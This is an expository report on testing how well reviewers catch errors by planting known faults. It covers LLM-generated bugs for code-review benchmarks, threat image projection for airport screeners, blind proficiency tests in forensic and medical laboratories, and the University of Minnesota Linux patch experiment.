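In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs, using more than 80 years of processor time. Most of the injected faults came from versions of LAVA. The programs also contained 50 known real vulnerabilities, and no fuzzer found any of them. Later versions of LAVA made faults that were harder to find, but they were still significantly easier to find than the real ones.

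The likely reason is that the injected faults were mostly close to the path that the fuzzers' inputs usually took through a program, while the real ones were far from it. A tool can put faults in rarely used code, but it may be unable to confirm that any input reaches them. An escape rate estimated from the injected faults would have been far too low here, since all 50 known real faults escaped.

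### Faults written by language models

A tester can ask a language model to plant a fault, or can collect the mistakes the model makes while trying to write correct code. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods by having an AI agent edit real Python projects, either to introduce a bug on purpose or to add a feature without breaking anything. In both cases, they kept edits that made an existing test fail.

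Most of the deliberate bugs were bookkeeping errors or mistakes about copying and changing data. The accidental bugs had a wider mix of types, closer to that of bugs from human edits. They also came in larger changes, which added 416 lines on average, compared with 12 for the deliberate bugs.

However, the accidental bugs weren't closer in difficulty to those recreated from human edits. The model Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 64% of the recreated bugs, 55% of the deliberate ones and 41% of the accidental ones. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern, though GPT-4o did worst on the deliberate bugs. The models already had a description of each problem, so these repair rates don't show how often a reviewer would notice the bugs.

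Planting bugs on request can work better when the agent gets more guidance. Qi and colleagues gave an agent a specific type of bug to insert and a part of a Java program that an existing test runs. After each attempt, the system reran the test and sent the agent the result, repeating this until the test failed. The researchers then paired 700 planted bugs with 700 historical ones and asked two AI models which bug in each pair was more realistic. The models picked the historical bug 51.6% and 52.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. They could recognize crude fakes, since their accuracy rose to 92% and 84.5% when the researchers added obvious signs of artificiality to some of the planted bugs.

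This is good evidence that the planted bugs resemble real ones in form, at least to AI judges who see only the changed code. It doesn't show that they are as hard to find as real ones. Both projects also kept only bugs that an existing test catches. In a company that runs its tests before review, those bugs would never reach the reviewer.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) comes closer to measuring how hard errors are for a reader to find, although its readers were 12 AI models. They judged whether circuit designs written in Verilog met their specifications, without running the designs. For 42 of the designs, there was both a mutant and a faulty version that a language model had produced while trying to get the design right. The reviewers missed the language model's bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and the mutant in 9 of 504 (1.8%). An escape rate estimated from the mutants would have been about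 a third of the true rate.

Andrews and colleagues ran test suites on the program Space and found mutants about as hard to catch as real faults. Mahmud suggests that a mutant stands out to a reader because it changes one symbol, whereas a model's own mistake sits in code that the model wrote to look right. If so, people may also find mutants too easy, but this experiment can't show that.

A model's failed attempts are an obvious source of planted errors for testing people who review AI-written code. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gathers faults from code by five language models and keeps only the most challenging. Even improved test suites caught at most about 30% of them. Because of this filtering, the set, like the Siemens faults, is useful for studying hard cases but unsuitable for estimating an overall miss rate. A tester who wants a more ordinary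 mix of bugs could start with *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025), which reports that functional and stability bugs are the most common categories in the studies it covers.

### A checklist for building and pretesting a set

1. List the kinds of error that reviewers ought to catch. Use past records and at least one other source, such as a slow second review of finished work.
2. Look for old errors in the same kind of material before inventing new ones, and avoid any that reviewers may remember. Mutation rules are fine for small slips. Omissions and misunderstandings usually need a person or a language model.
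3. Confirm that every planted item is an error. Six of the 120 faulty designs that Mahmud first collected worked properly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. They accounted for half of all the apparent misses.
4. Check the sound items just as carefully. One of the writers of *Fault-Based Testing* regularly used the line-ending program and believed it was correct, until using it as an example revealed a real fault.
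5. Compare the material with and without each planted error, in case the new error has corrected or hidden a real one.
6. Remove giveaways such as odd names, formatting and edit dates. Then show colleagues planted and real errors side by side and ask which are planted. Include a few obvious fakes to check that the judges are paying attention.
7. Measure difficulty with people who resemble the reviewers but won't take the test themselves. Give them the usual time, and mix the planted items with real errors whose locations are already known. Compare the hit rates for each kind of error, though this can't cover errors that everyone misses.
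8. Don't read too much into a small pretest. If five people look for 20 planted and 20 real errors, hit rates of 75% and 65% could easily differ by luck, since the standard error of the gap is more than six percentage points.
9. If the planted items are too easy or too hard overall, adjust the mix instead of simply throwing out both extremes.
10. Work on a separate copy, and list the correct version of every item along with its location.

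## Planting items in live work: threat image projection at airports

Threat image projection (TIP) tests airport screeners with pictures of threats rather than real objects hidden in bags. An editor can test a proofreader on a separate copy of a manual, but screeners inspect bags that are about to go on a plane, so a tester who hid a gun in one would have to get it out again. Because TIP adds nothing to the bags themselves, airports can run the test all day and collect very large records.

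### From the library to the second look

The software draws on a library of X-ray images of threats. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) studied a European airport with two libraries of about 1,000 images each, one for each type of X-ray machine. In each library, roughly 600 images showed homemade bombs, and the rest showed guns, knives and other prohibited items. Each object appeared in four images from different angles, so each library held only about 250 objects. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year.

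The software occasionally picks one of these images at random and merges it into the image of a passenger's bag at a random position. Airports usually do this with 1–4% of bags, and this airport did it with 2.9%, or about one in 34. Its screeners knew they were being monitored through TIP. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the software planted one. If it did, the screener inspects the image again without the planted threat, because the bag could also contain a real one. If it didn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. A screener who doesn't respond within a set time sees a message that they missed a planted threat, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*.

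The feedback can also mislead screeners who encounter threats only through TIP. They may take the message that nothing was planted to mean that the bag is safe, when it means that the bag needs to be searched. Buser and colleagues give this as one reason for airports to keep sending testers through the checkpoint with real objects.

The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose TIP hit rate falls below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalize screeners based on their scores. In the United States, managers check the scores every month and send officers who score below a secret target to remedial training, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress.

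TIP results can be lost even though the test is automatic. GAO found that nearly 14% of US airports had reported no TIP results for fiscal year 2013. Officials at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) said that software problems had kept TIP off for long periods on some new X-ray machines. Some older machines couldn't upload results automatically, and nobody had submitted them by hand. The agency was therefore using incomplete national results to decide which images to replace. In October 2016, according to GAO, it issued new procedures for collecting the results.

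### Projected threats and stored bags

Projecting a threat image into a passenger's bag gives a hit rate but no proper false alarm rate, because the system doesn't record which of the other alarms were correct. It records an alarm the same way whether the screener found a real knife or mistook an umbrella for a gun. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, many of the rejected bags broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids.

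Screeners differ greatly in how readily they signal a threat. Hofer and Schwaninger studied 333 cabin-baggage screeners and found individual alarm rates from 0% to 19% on bags without a projected threat. Two screeners with the same hit rate may therefore differ in how well they recognize weapons.

In checked baggage, airports can instead show screeners stored X-ray images of whole bags between the images of real bags. Only some of the stored images contain a threat, so an alarm on any of the others is certainly false. For the checked-baggage library in Hofer and Schwaninger's study, police experts chose 64 bombs to represent the different types. Each bomb appeared in eight bags of varying difficulty, and each bag also appeared without the bomb, making just over 1,000 images.

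Another advantage of stored bags is that they are the same for every screener. A projected threat appears in a different bag and position each time, so the same gun may be in plain view for one screener and behind a laptop for another. Staff can also inspect a stored bag beforehand and remove it from the library if it looks wrong or is much too easy.

The drawback is that a screener standing next to the conveyor belt would notice a bag on the monitor that no passenger had brought, so cabin screening has relied on projected threats. This could change at airports that adopt remote screening, which Buser (2023) describes in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. There, screeners inspect cabin bags from a separate room, where they couldn't check the monitor against the belt. For ordinary checkpoints, Hofer and Schwaninger suggest recording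 real finds separately and subtracting them from the alarms. That would give a more accurate false alarm rate, but somebody would have to record the outcome of every search.

### Images that look planted

Merging a stored image of a gun with an X-ray of an unrelated bag can produce an unrealistic picture. For example, the gun may seem to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an angle above neatly packed books. To find out how often this happens, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from a European airport on seven-point scales. At least 12 screeners rated each image. The researchers included extra images that screeners had missed at work, and corrected the results for this.

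The screeners judged that 24% of the images contained an artifact, meaning a visible flaw in how the threat had merged with the bag, and that 26% showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would leave it. At least one of these problems appeared in 34% of the images. Nearly all of these images showed threats projected onto loose items in a tray, such as jackets and shoes. Of the images with loose items, 65% had at least one problem, compared with 8% of those with a threat projected into a bag or suitcase.

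These ratings may overstate how many images stand out at work. The screeners had an hour-long introduction to the kinds of artifact before they began, and they knew that every image contained a projected threat. When the question was simply whether an image looked artificial, only 14% of the images did. But Riz à Porta and colleagues cite an ethnographic study in which screeners recognized some projected threats at work because they looked artificial.

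If screeners learn to spot artifacts, their scores rise even though they are no better at finding weapons. Suppose 34% of the projected threats look unnatural, and screeners catch all of those but only 75% of the rest. Their measured miss rate would be about 16% instead of 25%. Screeners might also start looking for artifacts instead of weapons, which would make the real inspection worse.

Removing the odd images would help, but if the airport stopped projecting threats onto trays altogether, screeners would learn that loose items never contain one. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend using trays in the test less often, but still often enough to hold screeners' attention.

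A library can also fail by leaving out a type of threat. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a T or an O among similar letters. Each target appeared in only 10% of the ordinary displays. They mixed in 50 planted displays that always contained a target, and pointed it out after the student responded. When all the planted targets were Ts, students became better at finding Ts in the ordinary displays but no better at finding Os, and the reverse held when the planted targets were Os.

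A further experiment with eye tracking suggested why. Students tended to look first at shapes that resembled the frequently planted letter. Letters on a plain background are much simpler than luggage, but if screeners respond similarly, regular practice on the library's guns may do little to help them find a weapon the library lacks. Their TIP scores would still go up, because the software tests them only on items in the library.

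### How many images make a reliable score

A screener may have a good month because they are skilled or because the software happened to pick easy images. Reliability measures how far scores reflect lasting differences between people instead of such luck. In the usual model, each observed score *X* is a true score *T* plus a random error *e* that is unrelated to it. The variances then add up, and reliability is the true scores' share of the total:

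reliability = var(T) / var(X) = var(T) / [var(T) + var(e)]

At a reliability of 0.8, real differences between screeners account for 80% of the variance in their scores. Nobody can observe the true scores, but two separate scores for the same screener have the same true score *T* and different errors. The correlation between the two scores across many screeners therefore estimates reliability.

The split-half method obtains two scores from a single test. Buser and colleagues applied it to 1,199,838 projected threats that 728 screeners had inspected between July 2015 and June 2019. They divided the data into half-year periods. Within each period, they sorted each screener's projected threats by date and paired neighboring ones. They then drew a number of pairs at random and put one threat from each pair in each half. They calculated each screener's hit rate in both halves, correlated the two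 rates across screeners, and averaged the correlations over 10,000 repetitions. Because the threats were paired by date, a screener who improved during the six months would improve in both halves.

The result is the reliability of a test only half as long as the one the screeners took. To find the reliability of a longer test, the researchers used the Spearman-Brown formula. If a test has reliability r₁, a test *k* times as long has reliability

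r₂ = k r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) r₁]

The formula follows from adding up *k* tests of equal length. Each person's true score becomes *k* times as large, so the variance of true scores grows by a factor of k². The errors are independent and partly cancel out, so their variance grows only by a factor of *k*. True scores then make up a larger share of the total variance. If two halves of 50 images each have a correlation of 0.5, the full set of 100 has a reliability of 1/1.5, or 0.67.

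It wasn't obvious that this would work for TIP, because each screener gets different images and skills can change over six months. Buser and colleagues checked it by using the correlation for 25 images per half to predict the correlations for between 5 and 50. The predictions matched the data well. The formula then gave the number of projected threats each screener would need:

| Reliability | First half-year | Last half-year | Average of all eight |
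|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 481 |

With threats in 2.9% of bags, a screener has to inspect about 4,300 bags to see 125 threats and about 16,600 to see 481. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 sufficient for a first indication or for comparing groups. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they cite advice to aim for at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. The average screener saw 345 projected threats in half a year, which would usually be enough for 0.8 but not for 0.9.

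A monthly score would be much less reliable. At the same rate, a screener would see about 58 projected threats in a month, and the formula gives a reliability of only about 0.52, so nearly half of the variance in monthly scores would be due to chance. US managers use monthly results to decide who needs retraining, although their officers may see more threats or harder ones than the screeners at this airport.

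### Why better scores became less reliable

The number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last, and the average hit rate rose over the same period. Random error in the scores fell, but the real differences between screeners shrank faster, probably because so many now had hit rates close to 100%.

Suppose screeners' true hit rates average 80%, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. A score from 100 images of similar difficulty has a random error of about 4 points, so its reliability is 36/(36 + 16), or about 0.7. If the average rises to 95% and the standard deviation falls to 2 points, the random error shrinks to about 2.2 points, but reliability falls below 0.5. The scores are then closer to the screeners' true hit rates but less useful for telling which screeners are better.

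Hit rates may have risen because the screeners improved through experience and training, or because the airport became better at selecting them. The screeners may also have come to recognize the objects in the library. Someone who worked there for all four years and saw the average number of projected threats would have seen about 2,760. Even if the airport's two libraries had no objects in common, that is roughly four appearances of each object, allowing for the minimum rate of replacement. Buser and colleagues couldn't separate familiarity from skill with their data, so the rise in hit rates is poor evidence that the airport became safer.

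They advise airports to replace more of the easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. According to GAO, the US agency similarly may replace images that nearly everyone catches, and it reviews those that officers often miss in case they are unrealistically hard. This should make the scores better at distinguishing better screeners from worse ones, but the average hit rate then depends partly on how the library is edited.

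Hofer and Schwaninger reported a weaker result in 2005, probably in large part because the threat images were easy to detect. They correlated screeners' hit rates on odd and even days. For the 333 cabin-baggage screeners, the correlation was 0.19 with one month of data and 0.33 with seven months. Correlations between successive periods were higher, but none exceeded 0.58. For 74 checked-baggage screeners, who saw stored images of whole bags, the odd-even correlation was 0.70 with one month of data and 0.94 with sixteen months.

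These correlations are for half-length tests, but correcting for that raises 0.33 only to about 0.50. The cabin screeners had high hit rates that differed little from person to person, and they had practiced on the same library for several weeks before the study. The checked-baggage library was harder, and its screeners had practiced on different images. The stored bags also removed the random variation in background and position, so the study can't show which difference mattered more. Buser and colleagues later found adequate reliability with projected threats in cabin baggage, so projection can't fully explain the low figures.

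The 2005 cabin data may have had another problem. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts that using seven times as many images would raise a correlation of 0.19 to about 0.62, but Hofer and Schwaninger found only 0.33. A shortage of images doesn't explain that gap, and the cause is unclear. Before relying on the formula, an airport should check that it fits the airport's own records, as Buser and colleagues did.

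### Checking scores against real objects

A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting artifacts. To test validity, researchers can compare TIP scores with covert tests, in which someone poses as a passenger and tries to carry a real prohibited object through the checkpoint. The earlier evidence was mixed. Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2018), in *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment*, were mainly evaluating a 72-image tablet test for US officers, but they also had TIP and covert results. The two had a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and no correlation in another, according to Buser and colleagues. (In a 2017 poster on the work, Mitroff and colleagues disclosed that two of them co-owned a company that assesses aviation security performance.)

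A low correlation between TIP scores and covert test scores is hard to interpret, because covert tests are expensive and each screener usually takes only a few. Suppose screeners' true hit rates on real objects average 79%, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, and each screener takes three covert tests. Differences in covert scores would then be mostly due to chance, and the scores' reliability would be about 0.08. Even if TIP measured exactly the same skill, with a reliability of 0.8, the expected correlation would be √(0.08 × 0.8), or about 0.25. A correlation of 0.31 could therefore be quite good, and finding no correlation could be due to chance.

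Buser and colleagues had data from 1,184 covert tests (the paper also gives the number as 1,194) of about 470 screeners. They included only tests in which the object was in a bag that went through a cabin-baggage X-ray machine. For each test, they averaged the screener's TIP results from the half-year before and the half-year after. They modeled the outcome of each test instead of giving each screener a covert-test score, and accounted for the test's difficulty, the type of object, the checkpoint and the machine.

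An increase of one standard deviation in a screener's TIP hit rate multiplied the odds of catching the object in a covert test (the chance of catching it divided by the chance of missing it) by about 1.5. The paper's text gives 1.481 and its table of results 1.463. Since the average covert hit rate was 79%, a screener one standard deviation above the average TIP hit rate would catch the object about 85% of the time, and a screener one standard deviation below it about 72%. This difference is useful for deciding who needs training, and it is fairly strong evidence that TIP measures more than skill at recognizing planted images.

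The scores are much less useful as an estimate of how many real weapons get through. The screeners' TIP hit rate was higher than 79%, and it approached or passed 90% in the later half-years. A manager who took a TIP score of 90% to mean that one threat in ten escaped would have underestimated the miss rate by a factor of two, judging by the covert tests. Riz à Porta and colleagues had expected TIP scores to be too high, because images with artifacts or implausible scenes should be easier to detect than real threats.

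The 79% isn't the true figure for attackers either, because the airport's own staff decided what to hide and how well to hide it. The airport's quality control team also graded each test by difficulty, and in Buser and colleagues' model, this grade made a larger difference to detection than the screener's TIP score. Under that model, an average screener at one of the checkpoints would find a gun in about 82% of the easiest tests, 61% of the intermediate ones and 35% of the hardest. The airport could have moved its average a long way in either direction by changing the mix of easy and hard tests.

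## Blind and announced tests: whether reviewers should know

Threat image projection is a blind test because airport screeners can't tell the test items from their ordinary work. They know that the software plants threats in some of the bags they inspect, but they don't know which bags. In an announced test, reviewers know which items are test items. Most tests of forensic and medical laboratories are announced. A vendor mails samples to the laboratory, which analyzes them and returns its answers, knowing that the vendor will grade them. Laboratories call this proficiency testing, and forensic laboratories must do it to keep their accreditation.

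### How a warning improves the score

A laboratory that recognizes a test sample can take extra care with it. Tkachenko, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*, note that chemists who know in advance which substance to look for can clean and adjust their instruments and prepare fresh reference solutions. A manager can also give the sample to the best analyst, or have the analyst measure it several times and report the average.

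Averaging alone can make a mediocre laboratory look good. Under the US rules that applied until the end of 2024, a blood lead result was acceptable if it was within 4 micrograms per deciliter of the target, or within 10% if that was more. If a laboratory's single measurements have random errors with a standard deviation of 3 micrograms per deciliter, about 18% of them would be unacceptable under the 4-microgram limit. Averaging *n* independent measurements reduces the standard deviation to 3/√*n*, so only about 6% of two-measurement averages and 2% of three-measurement averages would be unacceptable. If the laboratory averages its measurements on the test but measures patients' blood only once, patients get unacceptable results three to nine times as often as they occur on the test.

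Announced tests also leave out part of the job. A mailed kit has its own packaging and paperwork, so it can't test whether staff store ordinary samples properly or read the request forms. The vendor may also make the items easy, since the laboratories taking the test are its customers.

### The same samples with and without warning

In *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001) disguised test samples as patients' blood and sent them to up to 42 certified laboratories. The same laboratories also received portions of these samples in an announced test. Their results were unacceptable for 17.7% of the disguised samples and 4.5% of the announced ones.

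In the first phase, 13 of 22 laboratories did significantly worse on the disguised samples. Seven of these passed the announced test but fell below the 80% pass mark on the disguised samples. Parsons and colleagues infer that about 60% of laboratories make special efforts on announced samples, though they consider most of the differences too small to matter clinically. The inference is plausible, but a disguised sample also passes through a clinic and the laboratory's ordinary reception, where someone could mislabel or contaminate it. Such mistakes affect real patients too, so they belong in the error rate, but retraining the analysts wouldn't prevent them.

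A pilot study of environmental laboratories found a similar gap. EPA's *National Lead Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001) describes how 12 customers of accredited laboratories slipped test samples of dust and paint in with their own. The laboratories had recently analyzed samples from the same batches in an announced round, and all their results had fallen within the acceptable limits. In the blind test, 29 results, about 11%, fell outside those limits. Luck may explain part of the difference, because each laboratory had analyzed only one sample of each type in the announced round and the bad results came from a few laboratories. Some of the worst values were reporting mistakes, but the researchers also analyzed the data with these included, because a customer would have relied on them.

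Older studies mostly suggest that announced tests can overstate how well people do routine work. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, summarize a 1977 national comparison in which false negatives and false positives were both more frequent on blind samples. After the US Centers for Disease Control sent samples through the normal route for patients' specimens, Boone, Hansen and colleagues (1982) concluded in *Laboratory evaluation and assistance efforts* that good results on mailed tests don't necessarily mean good routine work.

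In drug testing, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that laboratories usually achieved 90% to 95% accuracy on announced tests. For *Crisis in Drug Testing*, a CDC study by Hansen, Caudill and Boone (1985), drug treatment clinics submitted prepared urine samples as if they came from patients. The 13 laboratories missed between 11% and 94% of the samples containing barbiturates. The announced tests used different samples, so we can't attribute the whole gap to secrecy. Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988) gave 50 laboratories both kinds of test. Their paper, *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, reported more apparent false negatives on the blind test, but also significant difficulty in carrying out the blind tests and comparing the two sets of results.

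Blind testing doesn't always turn up problems. In 2017, the US Department of Transportation (2017) stopped requiring employers to send blind samples to drug-testing laboratories. AlcoPro (2017), a company that sells testing supplies, says the department was satisfied after 25 years of blind samples without a false positive. That record is reassuring for truck drivers, who could lose their jobs over one, but it doesn't measure how often the laboratories missed drugs.

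### Houston's mock cases

The Houston Forensic Science Center, a public laboratory that mainly serves the city's police, has run blind tests since 2015. The procedure that Hundl and colleagues describe has six main steps:

1. Staff of the Quality Division, who work separately from the analysts and report to top management, study ordinary cases. They note what the police send in, how they package it and how they word their requests.
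2. The staff invent a case. They generate a case number in the police records system, take a name and birth date from a fake-name website, and pick a Houston address from an online map.
3. They prepare evidence with a known answer. For a drunk-driving case, they buy blood with a known alcohol concentration, remove the vendor's label and put the tubes in a standard police kit. Other cases use drugs that the police were about to destroy, or an object such as a crowbar that a volunteer has handled.
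4. They enter the case in the police evidence system and take the item to the police property room, where it gets a barcode label like any other.
5. If the item needs a request for analysis, they submit one in the name of an officer who has agreed to this. They then tell the officer, who might otherwise give the test away by not recognizing the case when an analyst calls.
6. When the analyst has finished, they compare the reported result with the expected one and record both, along with the dates, the methods and the analyst's name.

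Since 2017, the laboratory's software has been able to hide mock cases from everyone outside the Quality Division, but some supervisors still know about them. Firearms managers make the mock bullets, and drug supervisors test the confiscated drugs beforehand. The drug supervisors also assign the drug cases so that analysts who sit next to each other don't get similar samples. Any of these managers and supervisors could accidentally give a test away.

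From September 2015 to the end of 2018, the staff submitted 973 mock samples. Analysts completed 901 of them in that time and recognized 51 as tests. The 901 include 40 firearms re-examinations whose second examiners knew about the exercise. Analysts therefore recognized about 6% of the 861 that were supposed to be secret.

Most of the recognized samples were drugs. Two neighboring analysts had each received part of the same sample and noticed that their results were almost identical. Analysts spotted other mock cases by handwriting that was too neat for a police officer, by consecutive case numbers, or by fingerprints on a part of a crowbar that nobody would hold. One examiner thought a gun "smelled familiar" and correctly concluded that the case was a test, although she had never examined that gun.

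The Quality Division responded by writing with the non-dominant hand and studying police packaging more closely. It also gives a coffee-shop gift card to analysts who spot a mock case and explain how they spotted it, and charges them a dollar if the case is real. Without some reward, analysts might keep their suspicions to themselves, and the tester would count a test as blind even though the analyst had recognized it. But the reward made analysts more alert to tests, and some may now spend time looking for them.

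Hundl and colleagues, most of whom work for the laboratory, report that analysts completed all 901 samples satisfactorily. In one drug case, though, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a checked box asking for fingerprint work, and the drug analysis made that work impossible. In another case, an analyst captured only part of the text messages on a phone. The laboratory changed its procedures after both. A mailed kit would hardly have revealed the overlooked box, so the program may be more useful for finding such weaknesses than for its perfect score.

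The score is also much stronger evidence for some laboratory sections than for others. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 0.8% for toxicology, which had no errors in 381 samples, but about 11% for firearms, which had none in 25 secret cases.

Supplies cost little, except in toxicology, which spent about $29,000 on them in 2018. Labor is the greater expense. Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a program needs at least two full-time employees.

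### How to score "inconclusive"

Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets or cartridge cases to judge whether two of them came from the same gun. They can report an identification (the same gun), an elimination (different guns) or an inconclusive result. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, give the results of 51 mock cases that the Houston laboratory completed by June 2021:

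| | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 386 pairs from the same gun | 267 (69%) | 119 (31%) | 0 |
| 143 pairs from different guns | 37 (26%) | 106 (74%) | 0 |

Altogether, 225 of these 529 comparisons, or 42.5%, were inconclusive. (Neuman and colleagues give 40.3%, but that figure also counts 29 determinations about items unfit for comparison.)

The laboratory doesn't treat an inconclusive result as an error. Neuman and colleagues liken it to the detection limit of a chemical test, because some bullets carry too little information and an examiner forced to choose would sometimes choose wrongly. The results partly support this view. Examiners reached no conclusion in 62% of bullet comparisons but only 22% of cartridge-case comparisons, and cartridge cases pick up more marks because they touch more parts of a gun. The laboratory also made some cases hard on purpose, for example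 by using Glock pistols, which mark bullets poorly, so the share of inconclusive results in ordinary casework may be quite different.

If inconclusive results never count as errors, an examiner could get a perfect score by reporting one every time. In real cases, an inconclusive result can also cause detectives to miss a link between two shootings, or deprive a suspect of evidence that would have cleared their gun. Leaving these results out of the calculation doesn't help much, because the perfect record on pairs from different guns is then based on only 37 answers.

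A tester should at least report all three outcomes separately for each kind of pair, as in the table. To find out which inconclusive results were avoidable, the tester could have several experts examine each item in advance, without knowing the true answer, and record whether it supports a definite conclusion. An inconclusive result on an item they judged clear would count as a miss. Houston's firearms managers assessed the evidence beforehand but didn't consistently record which items they expected to be inconclusive. Even a good panel may share the profession's habits, so the record should also include the true answer.

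The Houston results also reflect the opinions of two examiners, because a second examiner checks each comparison and can normally see the first examiner's conclusions. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) cites a study of real cases in which the odds of disagreement were five times as high when the second examiner couldn't see the first's conclusions. In Houston's 40 blind re-examinations, the two examiners initially disagreed in eight.

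### A hard announced test

Firearms examiners usually make errors on 1% or less of the announced tests sold by Collaborative Testing Services, a major vendor, and often cite those results in court. Scurich and Albright point out that such tests are usually easy for any competent examiner, and that the company's president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier.

In 2023, the company sent out a harder test. Examiners had to say which of four bullets came from the same gun as a set of reference bullets. None of the four bullets did. One came from an obviously different type of gun, and almost everyone eliminated it. The other three came from a single gun that was harder to tell apart from the reference gun. For these three, 161 of 840 answers (19.2%) were false identifications, 48% were inconclusive and 32% were correct eliminations.

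The company accepted both eliminations and inconclusive results as correct. Leaving out the inconclusive results would raise the false positive rate on those bullets to 161 out of 433, or 37%, slightly above Scurich and Albright's maximum of 35%. Counting the inconclusive results as errors would bring the total error rate to 68%.

A committee of the examiners' professional association found that the company hadn't mixed up the samples, and attributed the errors to the examiners' decisions. Some had let irrelevant information influence them, and others had misunderstood their own laboratory's policy on inconclusive results. Scurich and Albright put more of the blame on the test, partly because the kits weren't equally hard. A laboratory that bought two of them found that only one had bullets marked clearly enough for a definite answer.

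Some examiners also assumed that at least one of the bullets had to match. People who know they are being tested may try to guess what the tester wants, and here that probably made their results worse. Announcing a test therefore doesn't always improve reviewers' results. Scurich and Albright note that real cases can create the same expectation, as when a detective asks an examiner to match a bullet to a suspect's gun.

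Houston's examiners made no false identifications in 143 blind comparisons of items from different guns. This doesn't show that secrecy made them more accurate, because the bullets, laboratories and checking procedures all differed. The jump from about 1% to 19% happened with no change in secrecy. A blind test made of easy items could understate error rates as much as an announced test.

### Notice, registers and removal

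Reviewers can know that a blind testing program exists without knowing which items are tests. Houston's analysts know that their workload includes mock cases, yet they recognize only about 6% of them. An employer can tell reviewers that tests will occur, what the tests are for and who will see the results, without saying when or where. The same notice can cover undercover tests at airport checkpoints. Notice may make people more careful, and Hundl and colleagues cite an estimate that blind testing reduces errors by as much as 46%. Testing without notice would measure reviewers' usual work, but probably only once, since reviewers will talk about the test when they find out.

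Somebody also has to keep track of every planted item. In the early years of the Houston program, the staff didn't always record which gun had fired which bullet. They later marked bullets with ultraviolet ink, which examiners don't see during their work, but some of the marks rubbed off. Neuman and colleagues excluded 12 comparisons because nobody could establish the correct answer.

In live work, losing track of a planted item can do more harm than leaving a gap in the data. If a mock cartridge case entered the national ballistics database, detectives could pursue a link that doesn't exist. Houston's staff therefore package mock cartridge cases like evidence that has already gone through the database, but don't enter them. They put volunteers' fingerprints in the local database under five false identities and use these prints only in mock property and nonviolent crimes, because examiners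 don't search the state and national databases in such cases. For DNA, the laboratory keeps mock profiles out of the national database by comparing new profiles with an internal list of staff and purchased samples.

### The Linux patches

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota ran a test with few of these safeguards on the people who review changes to Linux, the software at the core of most web servers and Android phones. Wu and Lu used invented names to email small patches to Linux maintainers. Each patch seemed to fix a minor problem but was meant to introduce a security flaw. *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits* (2021) describes the experiment.

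The researchers say they took care to prevent harm. When a maintainer approved a flawed patch, they immediately revealed the flaw, asked the maintainer not to use the patch and supplied a correct one. They reported doing this three times, and none of the flawed patches entered the Linux code. The university's ethics board decided that the work wasn't research on human subjects, although the researchers hadn't consulted it at the start.

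The Linux maintainers saw the unannounced test as an abuse of their time and trust. In April 2021, another member of Lu's group submitted faulty patches, which he said came from a new tool for finding bugs. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, thought they were another experiment. He asked other developers to stop accepting patches from the university and began removing its earlier contributions. The university suspended the research, and the group apologized in an open letter and withdrew the paper. The researchers said they hadn't asked permission because the maintainers would then have watched for the patches.

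The two sides also disagreed about the result. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, which investigated the incident, reported that maintainers had caught or ignored every invalid patch. It added that one patch the researchers had meant to be faulty was correct, because they had misunderstood the code. Even three flawed patches would have been far too few to estimate a miss rate.

Most of the harm came from uncertainty about what else the group might have planted. The maintainers had no independent list of the test patches, so developers rechecked 435 contributions from the university. They found 349 correct and 39 in need of repair, but ordinary mistakes could easily account for those 39.

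The researchers were right that asking each maintainer just before the test would have spoiled it. They could instead have asked a few of the project's leaders for permission and given them a list of the patches, along with the power to block any that passed review. The leaders could then have announced a test for sometime in the coming year and let maintainers opt out. Opting out matters more here than in Houston, because many Linux reviewers are volunteers or work for other companies, and none of them had agreed to let the university test them.

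## Covert tests of airport security checkpoints

Threat image projection (TIP) tests only the X-ray operator. In a covert test, a tester posing as a passenger carries a real object, such as a gun or a simulated bomb, and may also face a metal detector or body scanner, a pat-down and a bag search. Researchers used covert tests at a European airport to check TIP scores, but US agencies have mostly used them to test the whole checkpoint.

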